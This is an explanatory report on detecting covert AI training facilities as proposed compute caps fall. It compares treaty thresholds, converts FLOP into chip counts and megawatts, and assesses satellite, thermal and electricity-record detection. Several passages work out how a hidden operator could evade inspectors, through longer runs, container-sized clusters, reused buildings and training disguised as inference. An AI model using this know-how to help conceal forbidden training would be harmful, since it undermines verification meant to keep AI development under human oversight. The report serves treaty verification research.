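# Can covert AI training facilities be detected as compute limits fall?

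## What would a halt forbid, and how large is the smallest forbidden facility?

Covert AI training facilities are secret computing sites that a government or company would use to train AI models larger than an international agreement allows. No such agreement is in force, but several groups have drafted one, usually to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at every cognitive task. The drafts rely largely on controlling hardware. A cap on computing power will restrain a party that wants to cheat only if the other parties have a good chance of finding its computers.

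Current AI models consist of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train a model by feeding it data and repeatedly making small adjustments to the weights, using specialised chips that work in parallel for weeks or months. They measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, and about 30 models had passed that level by 2025, according to the *Summary* of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

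### Why the limits fall on chips

Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, alter it and send it across a border in seconds, but the supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines TSMC needs to do so. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

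MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that limiting what a model can do would be better in principle than limiting the computation used to train it. But nobody can know a model's abilities until its training is over, and by then the dangerous model exists. Developers can estimate computation before a run begins, and outsiders can check the estimate by monitoring the chips. However, computation is an imprecise measure of ability. Better data and algorithms give a more capable model for less computation, and researchers understand poorly how much ability a developer can add after the main training run, or by letting a finished model compute for longer on each answer.

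Some recent proposals return to limits based on capability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes regulating when AIs above a specified capability level may be developed, beginning with American law. That can work for a company that submits its models for testing, but the operator of a secret facility would not submit any, so the search for one has to start from the computation its operator would need.

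### What MIRI's draft would ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is MIRI's draft, written in full treaty language, for a coalition led by the United States and China. Developers may train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they must report the run beforehand, hand over the training code, open the data to supervised inspection and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft prohibits training unless the coalition's technical body grants an exception, for example for medical tools or self-driving vehicles.

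The draft agreement sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is further training of an existing model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Inspectors can't recall those copies, but an agreement can still restrict the computation used to improve them.

The draft also limits hardware, regardless of how it is used. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s must be in a registered, monitored facility, and each state has 120 days to find and register the clusters on its territory. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and one H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, the usual number format for training. Chips count as a single cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or share a task over a network.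 Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university laboratory might own about that many, far more than a hobbyist would. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) calls this the most restrictive proposal in the literature, but still suggests amending the registration rule to limit memory as well as speed, to catch runs that an operator splits among many small sites.

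Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 so that the hardware rule would fit the training rules. By their calculation, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the main ban begins. The rules fit less well for post-training, because the same cluster could break that ban, set at 10^23 FLOP, in 73 days. MIRI admits in its explanation of the thresholds that clusters of this size probably cannot be monitored reliably. It accepted this because it gave more weight to keeping the permitted models weak.

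### Other ceilings, and why they would come down

MIRI's ceiling is low. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two openly available 2025 models that came close to the best of their day, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and a run at the ceiling would cost about a million dollars. Other proposals allow much larger runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling, and Aguirre proposes 10^27. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, also bans training above 10^27. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these ceilings.

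| Proposal | Ban on training above | Oversight of training above | Rules on computing speed, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Registration above 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Oversight above about 1,000, ban above about 100,000 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Oversight above about 100, ban above about 10,000 |

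Aguirre's speed limits apply to how fast a model runs as well as to its training, so they are not registration rules in MIRI's sense. Existing laws use similar thresholds but do not forbid training runs of any size. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting requirements on developers who train models with more than 10^26.

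All the ceilings become less effective over time because the same amount of computation can train a more capable model every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three a year as researchers find better algorithms, and MIRI says that more recent data suggest a much faster decline. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a global cap at 10^24 FLOP because ChatGPT's training run was around that size, and a treaty draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, picked the same figure for its moratorium. MIRI arrived at the same figure in 2025, when a run of that size could produce a far better model than ChatGPT. If the threefold rate has held since, somebody in late 2026 can match the best 10^24 FLOP model of late 2025 with about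 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year, the limit must fall about tenfold every two years to hold the permitted level steady. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise the limit regularly, and lower it whenever a model reaches a given score on broad tests with less computation than its predecessors needed. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could propose changes and the director-general could impose urgent ones for thirty days. If the parties left the limit unchanged, lawful, unmonitored runs would produce increasingly capable models until some were dangerous.

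The hardware threshold has to fall at the same pace. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents and dividing by three each year, the largest cluster that may go unregistered is smaller than a single H100 in the third year. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the rule would start to cover home computers after another year or two. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, which is their main reason for a more contentious part of the draft, a ban on research that would make training much more efficient. How well that ban works matters a great deal for detection, because it determines how fast the smallest forbidden facility shrinks.

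### Keeping, tracking and finding chips

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors must keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work, make sure newly made chips go into monitored facilities, and find hidden chips. A falling limit hinders some of these tasks more than others.

When chips are monitored, inspectors know where they are and can mount cameras, measure power and network traffic, rerun a sample of the declared work and, if they still have doubts, cut the electricity. These checks apply to each chip, so they work as well under a limit of 10^24 as under 10^27, though the lower limit costs more to enforce because more owners could violate it. There is some evidence that fairly unobtrusive checks can be enough. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a power meter, placed outside the chips, that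 detects training disguised as inference, the ordinary running of a finished model for its users. It caught most disguised runs within a day. With the strongest disguise tested, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, and the disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result. That is a good result for a passive instrument, but inspectors must first get the meter into the building.

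Inspectors can follow each new chip from fabrication to installation because the supply chain is narrow. A handful of factories make the advanced processors, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory. In the worst case, governments could stop production. A lower compute limit makes small thefts in transit more worthwhile, and eventually it would make a small secret chip factory worthwhile too. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such a factory would still be larger and easier to notice than the facilities its chips would fill, so hidden data centres would become undetectable well before hidden factories did.

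Inspectors looking for hidden chips start without a location. They depend on signs such as heat, cooling equipment, electricity use, purchases and staff. A limit ten times lower makes the target ten times smaller, which weakens most of these signs and increases the number of ordinary buildings that look the same. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this task fails first as limits fall. If the tracking of new chips works, the search is limited to chips that were already in private hands when the agreement began. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) had already recommended, because of the same difficulty, that states track chips rather than rely on spotting secret data centres.

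In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a plan that would delay superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Rodriguez and Cox's summary treats the plan as verifiable because about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that their owners can declare, and because a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. The second reason holds only while the open projects keep advancing, which they would not do under a strict halt. A hidden project would then need only enough chips to cross the forbidden threshold, however small its share of the world's total. For the same reason, Scher and colleagues insist on locating old chips instead of letting new, monitored ones outnumber them.

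### From FLOP to megawatts

How many chips is enough? The conversion that follows is this text's own calculation. It takes the total computation of a run, works out how many H100s could complete it in a given time, and multiplies by the power that each chip needs together with its server and cooling:

chips = FLOP ÷ (990 trillion per second × 40% × duration in seconds)

power = chips × 1.3 kilowatts

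The 40% is utilisation, the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. An H100 at 40% performs 396 trillion operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP over ninety days (7.78 million seconds). A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore needs 325 chips, which draw 0.42 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) at 1.3 kilowatts each.

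Power rises in proportion to computation, so a tenfold change in the limit changes the size of the facility tenfold. The table repeats the calculation for a run that lasts a year, and for newer hardware, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. This is a single rack of 72 chips with a combined speed of 162,000 trillion operations per second in Rahman's list, or about 164 H100-equivalents. Its power, 150 kilowatts per rack with cooling, is an assumption.

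| Size of run | H100s, 90 days | Power | H100s, one year | Power | NVL72 racks, 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 0.4 MW | 80 | 0.1 MW | 2 | 0.3 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 4 MW | 800 | 1 MW | 20 | 3 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 42 MW | 8,000 | 10 MW | 200 | 30 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | 420 MW | 80,000 | 104 MW | 2,000 | 300 MW |

The smallest forbidden facility varies greatly in size between proposals. A facility that breaks Aguirre's limit of 10^27 within 90 days needs as much power as a city, while one that breaks MIRI's limit in the same time needs only a few hundred chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container, so the hardware for a run that breaks MIRI's limit would fit in three or four containers, or in two racks of the newer type.

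Power per chip is the least certain input. An H100 alone draws 700 watts. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with 10 MW, or 1.0 kilowatt each, while an operator with older servers and poor cooling might need 1.5 kilowatts. Using 1.0 kilowatt would lower every H100 power figure in the table by about a quarter, and using 1.5 would raise it by about 15%. Both changes are small compared with the tenfold differences between rows.

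The assumed training speed matters more. Scher and colleagues assume that the operator trains in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's rate, and reaches 50% of the chip's top speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Each chip then does 2.5 times as much work as in the table, and 10^24 FLOP in 90 days takes 130 chips and 0.17 MW. At that speed, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the same ceiling in under twelve days, and one of 100,000 in less than three hours. The table therefore probably overstates what a skilled operator needs.

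An operator can reduce the power a training run needs by making it last longer. A run of a given size on given chips uses about the same energy however long it takes (some 900 megawatt-hours for 10^24 FLOP), so doubling the time halves the power. But if chips and algorithms improve quickly, a run that starts later on better equipment will overtake one that has been going for years. Rahman calculates the longest run worth starting as one divided by the sum of the yearly growth rates of hardware, software and spending. At present rates, this is about four and a half months. Under a halt like MIRI's, Rahman assumes that hardware improves by 6% a year, software improves by 50% and spending grows by 3%. The equivalent continuous rates are about 0.06, 0.41 and 0.03, which sum to 0.49 when added before rounding, so the longest run worth starting is 740 days.

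A successful halt slows AI progress, which makes very long training runs worthwhile, and longer runs can use smaller facilities. Over 740 days, 10^26 FLOP takes about 4,000 H100s and 5 MW instead of 42 MW, and 10^24 FLOP takes 40 H100s and about 50 kW. But over two years something can go wrong or somebody can talk, so Rahman expects some evaders to prefer shorter runs.

MIRI's draft forbids even smaller facilities, down to 17 unregistered H100s in one room, which draw about 22 kilowatts. It also forbids post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which would take 33 chips and 42 kilowatts to do within 90 days under the table's assumptions. Very few detection methods would be likely to notice either. These are also the least alarming violations, and the draft sets its registration limit low partly to leave a margin between what is illegal and what is dangerous. A more useful target for inspectors is a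 facility that can train a prohibited model from scratch in a reasonable time. Such a facility would draw between 0.1 and 0.5 MW under MIRI's ceiling, and between 5 and 50 MW under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP.

### How fast the facility shrinks

Those ranges assume today's chips and algorithms. Suppose instead that a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, and that reaching it currently takes 10^26 FLOP, which requires 42 MW for 90 days. Each year, better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach that level, and better chips reduce the electricity used per unit of computation. The power needed for a 90-day run therefore falls each year by a factor equal to the product of the two gains.

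At the present rate, software efficiency improves threefold a year, and hardware energy efficiency is assumed to improve 1.6 times a year. Together these gains divide the power needed by 4.8 each year. Under a halt, Rahman assumes yearly gains of 1.5 times for software and 1.06 times for hardware, which together divide the power by 1.59 each year. The 1.06 is a gain in computing speed per dollar, used here as a stand-in for energy efficiency, which may not improve at the same rate.

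| Years from now | Power at present rates | Power under Rahman's halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 MW | 42 MW |
| 1 | 9 MW | 27 MW |
| 2 | 1.8 MW | 17 MW |
| 3 | 0.4 MW | 10.5 MW |
| 5 | 0.02 MW | 4 MW |

At present rates, the 42 MW facility drops below 10 MW, roughly the size under which satellite images have so far proved unreliable, in about eleven months. Under the halt, this takes a little over three years. A facility that starts at 420 MW, enough for 10^27 FLOP, takes about two and a half years at present rates and eight under the halt. The last row is somewhat doubtful because it assumes the trend continues without interruption for five years, by which time a training run that now needs 42 MW would need only the power used by 16 H100s. But even if the software trend slowed by half, the facility in the first column would reach 10 MW long before most treaties have finished their first round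 of inspections.

The trend need not be smooth either. Ho and colleagues, whom the MIRI draft cites, estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would shrink the same facility from 42 MW to about 6 MW at once. Inspectors would have no warning, and they might not know about it if the discovery were made in secret.

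Software accounts for most of the decline, and possibly nearly all of it for a hidden facility. If governments successfully track new chips, a covert operator has only the chips it held when the agreement began, so it doesn't benefit from better hardware. If software efficiency improves threefold each year, that alone brings the 42 MW facility under 10 MW in about 16 months. At 1.5 times a year, it takes three and a half years.

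## What can satellites see, and at what size do they fail?

A search for hidden facilities would probably start with satellites, because governments can use them to photograph other countries without their permission. Satellites work well on the largest AI sites, some of which cover several square kilometres. The public evidence suggests that they become unreliable at around 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, but that figure comes from a very small test.

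### What a data centre looks like from above

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and a modern AI facility usually needs cooling equipment outside the building to remove it. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water. From above, it looks like a large rectangular block with a row of round fan openings, some more than five metres across. An air-cooled chiller is a smaller box, shaped roughly like a shipping container, with a grid of small fans on top. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, where satellites cannot see them.

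Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a public database of large AI sites, also looks for backup generators and substations. According to its *Methodology*, the generators are usually diesel units in a row along the side of the building; a substation, which takes power from the grid, is a grey slab covered in boxes and cables. The combination is distinctive, though any one of these might stand beside an ordinary factory. A warehouse may have the same large flat roof, but only lorries and loading bays around it.

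The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), warns that these features vary a lot between companies and countries. In China and the Gulf states, for example, substations are often indoors. An analyst needs images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less to recognise most of the equipment, and under 30 centimetres to make out the fans on a chiller. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-metre pixels, enough to show cleared land and new buildings.

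Sites are easiest to recognise during construction, when workers clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and roof, and install cooling equipment. A project usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of computer racks the building will hold. After it opens, little changes outside except the cars in the car park. Satellite companies keep old images, so an analyst who later becomes suspicious of a building can review its construction. That doesn't help if the operator has put its chips in an existing building, which the federation says is common for smaller data centres.

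### From counting fans to estimating power

Epoch AI's staff start with written leads more often than with pictures. They collect company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases. If a report gives only a county, they search that area in Google Earth and free satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land there, with buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They sometimes find other sites along the way. While looking for a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio, they also found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

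Once analysts have a location, they buy sharper images and look for official documents. Data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the permit lists the number and size of those generators. Owners often install enough backup power to cover the site's peak demand, so the permit can be used to roughly estimate that demand, though many of the largest AI sites now have much less backup.

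The staff then estimate power from the cooling equipment. They studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a formula that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two further steps give the power of the site:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

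IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch divides IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server. It usually has to infer the type of chip from the building's owner and opening date.

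Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good test of the formula because a permit provides an independent figure. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, for which the formula gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. At the industry standard of three gallons per minute per ton of cooling, and 4,396 watts per ton, that flow corresponds to 211.7 MW, within 1% of the formula's result. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry uses the same methods to estimate that the whole site has 237 MW of IT power and about 199,000 H100-equivalents. Each fan on the building removes about 15 MW of heat, so a hidden 10 MW facility would need less cooling than one such fan provides.

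Epoch warns that the true capacity can be up to twice as high or half as low as its formula predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch had another estimate to compare, the formula gave between 77% and 118% of it, and Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. These checks somewhat overstate the formula's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted it using the same reference data. The result also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's staff initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the formula gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. An error of a factor of two hardly matters to someone looking for a hidden site, but it matters more to an inspector checking whether a declared site has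 twice as many chips as its owner admits.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. An earlier version, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, covered 15%. The improvement suggests that continued searching finds more sites, but we can infer little from it about hidden ones, because Epoch's leads come mostly from announcements, journalists and permits. An operator breaking a treaty would try to avoid all three. Epoch says that it may miss many sites under 100 MW, and that together they could hold a significant share of the world's AI chips. The sites it does follow are getting much larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected 1.4 million H100-equivalents for the most powerful site of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, compared with 100,000 for the leading sites of mid-2024.

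Amazon's standard data centre building is an exception. It has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which probably draw well over 10 MW. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. For now, a large facility can lack visible fans, the most useful sign, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

### Checking a known site

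The Federation of American Scientists applied these methods to two sites whose locations were already public. In October 2024 Khazna Data Centers announced a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with twenty halls of 5 MW each. The company said on 15 October that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows that workers hadn't finished laying the foundations. Later images suggest the steel was only nearing completion in August.

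The federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the company had also promised to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and in April it gave December 2026 as the end date for the first phase, which fits the images much better. An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units near a housing development. Nothing in that image would have led an analyst to expect a data centre.

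The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which has about 200,000 chips. The local utility had published capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW for two of the three substations visible there, and the federation inferred about 150 MW for the third because it was roughly as large as the second. The utility later announced another 150 MW, which supported that estimate. Counting the cooling equipment gave a much less precise estimate of 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. The report's author had helped Epoch annotate its images of Colossus, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch's method.

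Colossus also provides an example close to treaty verification, because outsiders knew the site's address and the permitted number of gas turbines and only needed to count them. xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, within the 15 that the authorities had by then approved permanently.

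### Searching without an address

The federation considers satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because many look too generic. Cost is a lesser obstacle for a government. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so photographing a country the size of China once would cost about $144 million at the lowest price. Sharp images would cost far more, but large states have their own satellites. Examining millions of buildings is harder. It requires software, and the federation describes automatic detection of data centres as still mostly conceptual.

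In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in Clymer's sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the 0.5 MW sites was a small university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten take their 10 MW threshold from these results.

Four sites are too few to estimate how often the program would miss small facilities. Even if it detected half of them, it would miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The sample also has no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection might stay reliable well below 10 MW or start to fail right at 10 MW. The perfect record above 10 MW is also hard to judge, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites Clymer tested. Finding 20 out of 20 would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 86%,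 and we would need 59 detections without a miss to be 95% confident that the rate is above 95%.

A more serious gap is that Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate, which matters because a program that flagged every flat-roofed building would also find every large data centre. They acknowledge that their threshold depends on one piece of open research, and that more effort or the methods of intelligence agencies might find smaller sites. None of the results involve operators trying to avoid detection.

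*Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) is a broader test of a somewhat different task, sorting satellite images into ten classes of infrastructure. It fitted a simple classifier to each of several general-purpose AI models pretrained on large image collections. It scored them by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of real data centres a model finds with the share of its guesses that are correct. The best model scored 0.51 on data centres, which might mean missing half of them and being wrong about half the buildings it flags. A baseline with random, untrained features scored 0.29. The models did even worse on transmission substations, where the best score was 0.20.

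These models were not built specifically to find data centres, and a specialised program with sharper images would probably do better. But the scores suggest that software could not reliably search a whole country today, even for undisguised sites.

If 10 MW is the right detection threshold, satellites are useful for enforcing some proposed limits and almost useless for others. A 10 MW facility of H100s could complete a run of about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A run at Aguirre's ceiling would need a facility 42 times as large to finish in the same time, which would be very hard to miss, but a run at MIRI's ceiling would need a facility smaller than any in Clymer's sample.

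### Why small sites look ordinary

The number of H100-equivalents in a facility determines how much heat it has to remove, and that heat determines what equipment stands outside. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three facility sizes using manufacturers' reference designs and the US Energy Information Administration's 2018 survey of commercial buildings.

| Facility | Heat | Cooling equipment outside | Share of US commercial buildings with such equipment |
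|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Cooling towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², and 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floorspace |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioning on 43% of buildings, with 58% of floorspace |

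Clymer's figures suggest that the building for a 10 MW facility can be about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Cooling towers of the necessary size are only economical above 5 to 10 MW, and in the United States they mostly serve buildings at least nine times as large. An analyst therefore looks for a small building with the cooling equipment of a large one. The United States has several million buildings, so the 3% in the table still amounts to more than 100,000, but most of those have small rooftop units instead of tall rows of cooling equipment on the ground.

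Standard 1 MW designs use air-cooled chillers and no cooling towers. The same chillers cool hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider them unremarkable. The survey supports this less clearly than they suggest. If 3% of buildings have central chillers but account for 19% of floorspace, those buildings are on average about six times as large as a typical commercial building. A row of chillers beside a very small building would therefore be a little unusual. However, a 1 MW cluster could occupy part of an ordinary office or factory, where its chillers would not be a clue.

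A 0.1 MW facility can fit entirely in a shipping container, and its condensers are the same kind that cool a shop. Sharper images do not help, because there is no visible difference to find. A facility able to exceed MIRI's ceiling in 90 days falls between this size and the previous one.

The survey covers only the United States, and other countries have different buildings and climates. Chillers are probably common on much smaller buildings in hot, rich cities, and they would stand out more in cold regions. Inspectors would need a similar survey of each country they meant to search.

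Aircraft and drones can take centimetre-resolution pictures from the side as well as from above, which may settle whether an unclear box on a roof is a chiller. But they photograph only the outside, so small facilities pose the same problem for them as for satellites. They also need access to the airspace. The flight that counted the turbines in Memphis took place over an American city, whereas a government hiding a facility could refuse permission. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this makes aerial surveillance weakest against states, the actors most likely to build a large hidden facility.

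### Looking for heat instead

A disguised building still has to get rid of its heat, and thermal cameras might detect it. The United States' Landsat satellites collect free thermal images of most of the world's land, in which each pixel covers 100 by 100 metres. Averaged over one pixel, a 10 MW facility gives off 1,000 watts per square metre, about the same as the midday sun delivers. A 1 MW facility gives off 100 watts per square metre, and a 0.1 MW facility gives off 10. On these figures, a 10 MW site ought to be obvious even in daylight, and a 1 MW site should show up at night.

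However, the heat mostly does not reach the camera. Chillers and cooling towers release it as warm or moist air, which soon rises and mixes with the surrounding air, while a thermal satellite measures the temperature of surfaces such as roofs, roads and grass. The writer Andy Masley raised this point against a study that appeared to show data centres warming the land around them. He argued that the study had mostly measured the roofs of new buildings. These are hotter than the fields they replace, so any warehouse would produce a similar effect.

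If a tenth of a site's waste heat warms surfaces and the rest leaves as warm air, the average temperature of a Landsat pixel would rise by roughly 7°C for a 10 MW site, 0.7°C for 1 MW and 0.07°C for 0.1 MW. This assumes that a surface loses about 15 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than its surroundings, a typical value in a light wind. Neighbouring roofs can differ by several degrees because of colour and material alone. The one-tenth share is a guess, and the real share may well be smaller, which would make detecting even the 10 MW site uncertain.

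Sharper thermal cameras solve part of the problem. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal images, published one with 3.5-metre pixels of a bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas, one of the largest data centres in the United States. About 800 of these pixels fit into one Landsat thermal pixel, so the heat of a single chiller is no longer averaged with that of the car park next to it, and cooling systems, substations and other heavily loaded equipment show up separately. The company's second satellite, launched in March 2026, can take equally sharp images.

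The site SatVu photographed at Rockdale is very large, its address was already known, and its computers mine bitcoin. A site full of AI chips would look much the same in a thermal image, and a hospital with busy chillers would look like a smaller version. The Federation of American Scientists left the thermal study of data centres to future research, and no public test seems to have measured how many small sites a thermal camera would find or how often it would be wrong.

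Thermal images are more useful for telling whether a building is in use. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW data centre building in Vineland whose owner had reported an opening date of October 2025. By March 2026 the building looked finished, with all its rooftop cooling in place, but SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, concluded from a thermal review that it was not operating. An inspector could use the same technique to check a site that a government claims to have shut down.

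Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking how a building's temperature changes over a day. Chips that train a model run day and night, so a data centre should stay within a narrow temperature range, while offices warm up in the morning and cool down in the evening. This seems more promising than looking for a single hot spot, but it needs several images of the same building within 24 hours. Landsat usually passes at about the same time each morning, so its ordinary images can't show the pattern. Cold stores and some factories also run around the clock, so they may look similar to a data centre. Thermal cameras perform even worse on underwater sites. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, 2026) expect them to miss a working underwater data centre except in shallow, calm water.

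### The cost of false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose one hidden facility stands among 100,000 similar buildings, roughly the number of American buildings with central chillers, and a program recognises the facility 90% of the time but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The program will flag about 1,000 buildings by mistake, and it has a 10% chance of missing the facility. Each flagged building has only about a one in 1,100 chance of being the hidden facility.

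A team that visited ten buildings a week would need almost two years to check the list. At present rates of progress, the power needed to train a model of given ability falls more than twentyfold in that time, so by the end the team would be looking for facilities much larger than a developer would need. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would cut the list to ten buildings, but current software is probably far less accurate than that. If data centres made up a tenth of the images in *Infra-Bench CLS*, the best model's score would be consistent with finding half the data centres and wrongly flagging about 5% of everything else. At that rate, a search of 100,000 buildings would produce about 5,000 false leads.

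Large data centres are much easier to search for because there are fewer of them. Pilz and Heim (2023), cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The first estimate is probably too low, since it leaves out many Chinese and private company sites. But inspectors could visit every site above 10 MW over a few years if governments agreed. They might have to, because satellites are unlikely to be able to tell an AI data centre from any other kind, as Scher and Thiergart note.

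For smaller sites, inspectors need other evidence to shorten the list before they visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends satellite, aerial and infrared images mainly in combination with inspections of suspect sites. In the example above, a second test with the same 90% and 1% rates would reduce the 1,000 false leads to ten, while the chance of catching the real facility would fall from 90% to 81%. This assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. Hospitals and cold stores that resemble data centres because of their chillers also use a lot of electricity day and night, so a test based on electricity use may flag many of the same buildings.

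## Can electricity records find sites that satellites miss?

Electricity use can distinguish a data centre from an office, a school or an ordinary warehouse, though it may not distinguish one from a hospital or a cold store. Training draws a high and nearly constant load, while most businesses use far less power after closing. An electricity supplier could search its records for customers whose use hardly falls at night, without photographing or visiting any sites.

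Utilities searching for illegal bitcoin mines have found thousands, most of them probably too small for satellites to pick out. But most of the miners were stealing their power, which gave the utilities an advantage that treaty inspectors would probably lack.

### What a compute site looks like on the meter

Engineers measure how flat a load is by its load factor, the average power divided by the peak. An office that draws 100 kilowatts for ten hours and 20 for the other fourteen has a load factor of 0.53. A cluster that trains a model without a break has a load factor close to 1, but so do some ordinary customers. Koopmanschap and Barten list the customers an inspector would have to rule out at each size, using counts of data centres from Pilz and Heim.

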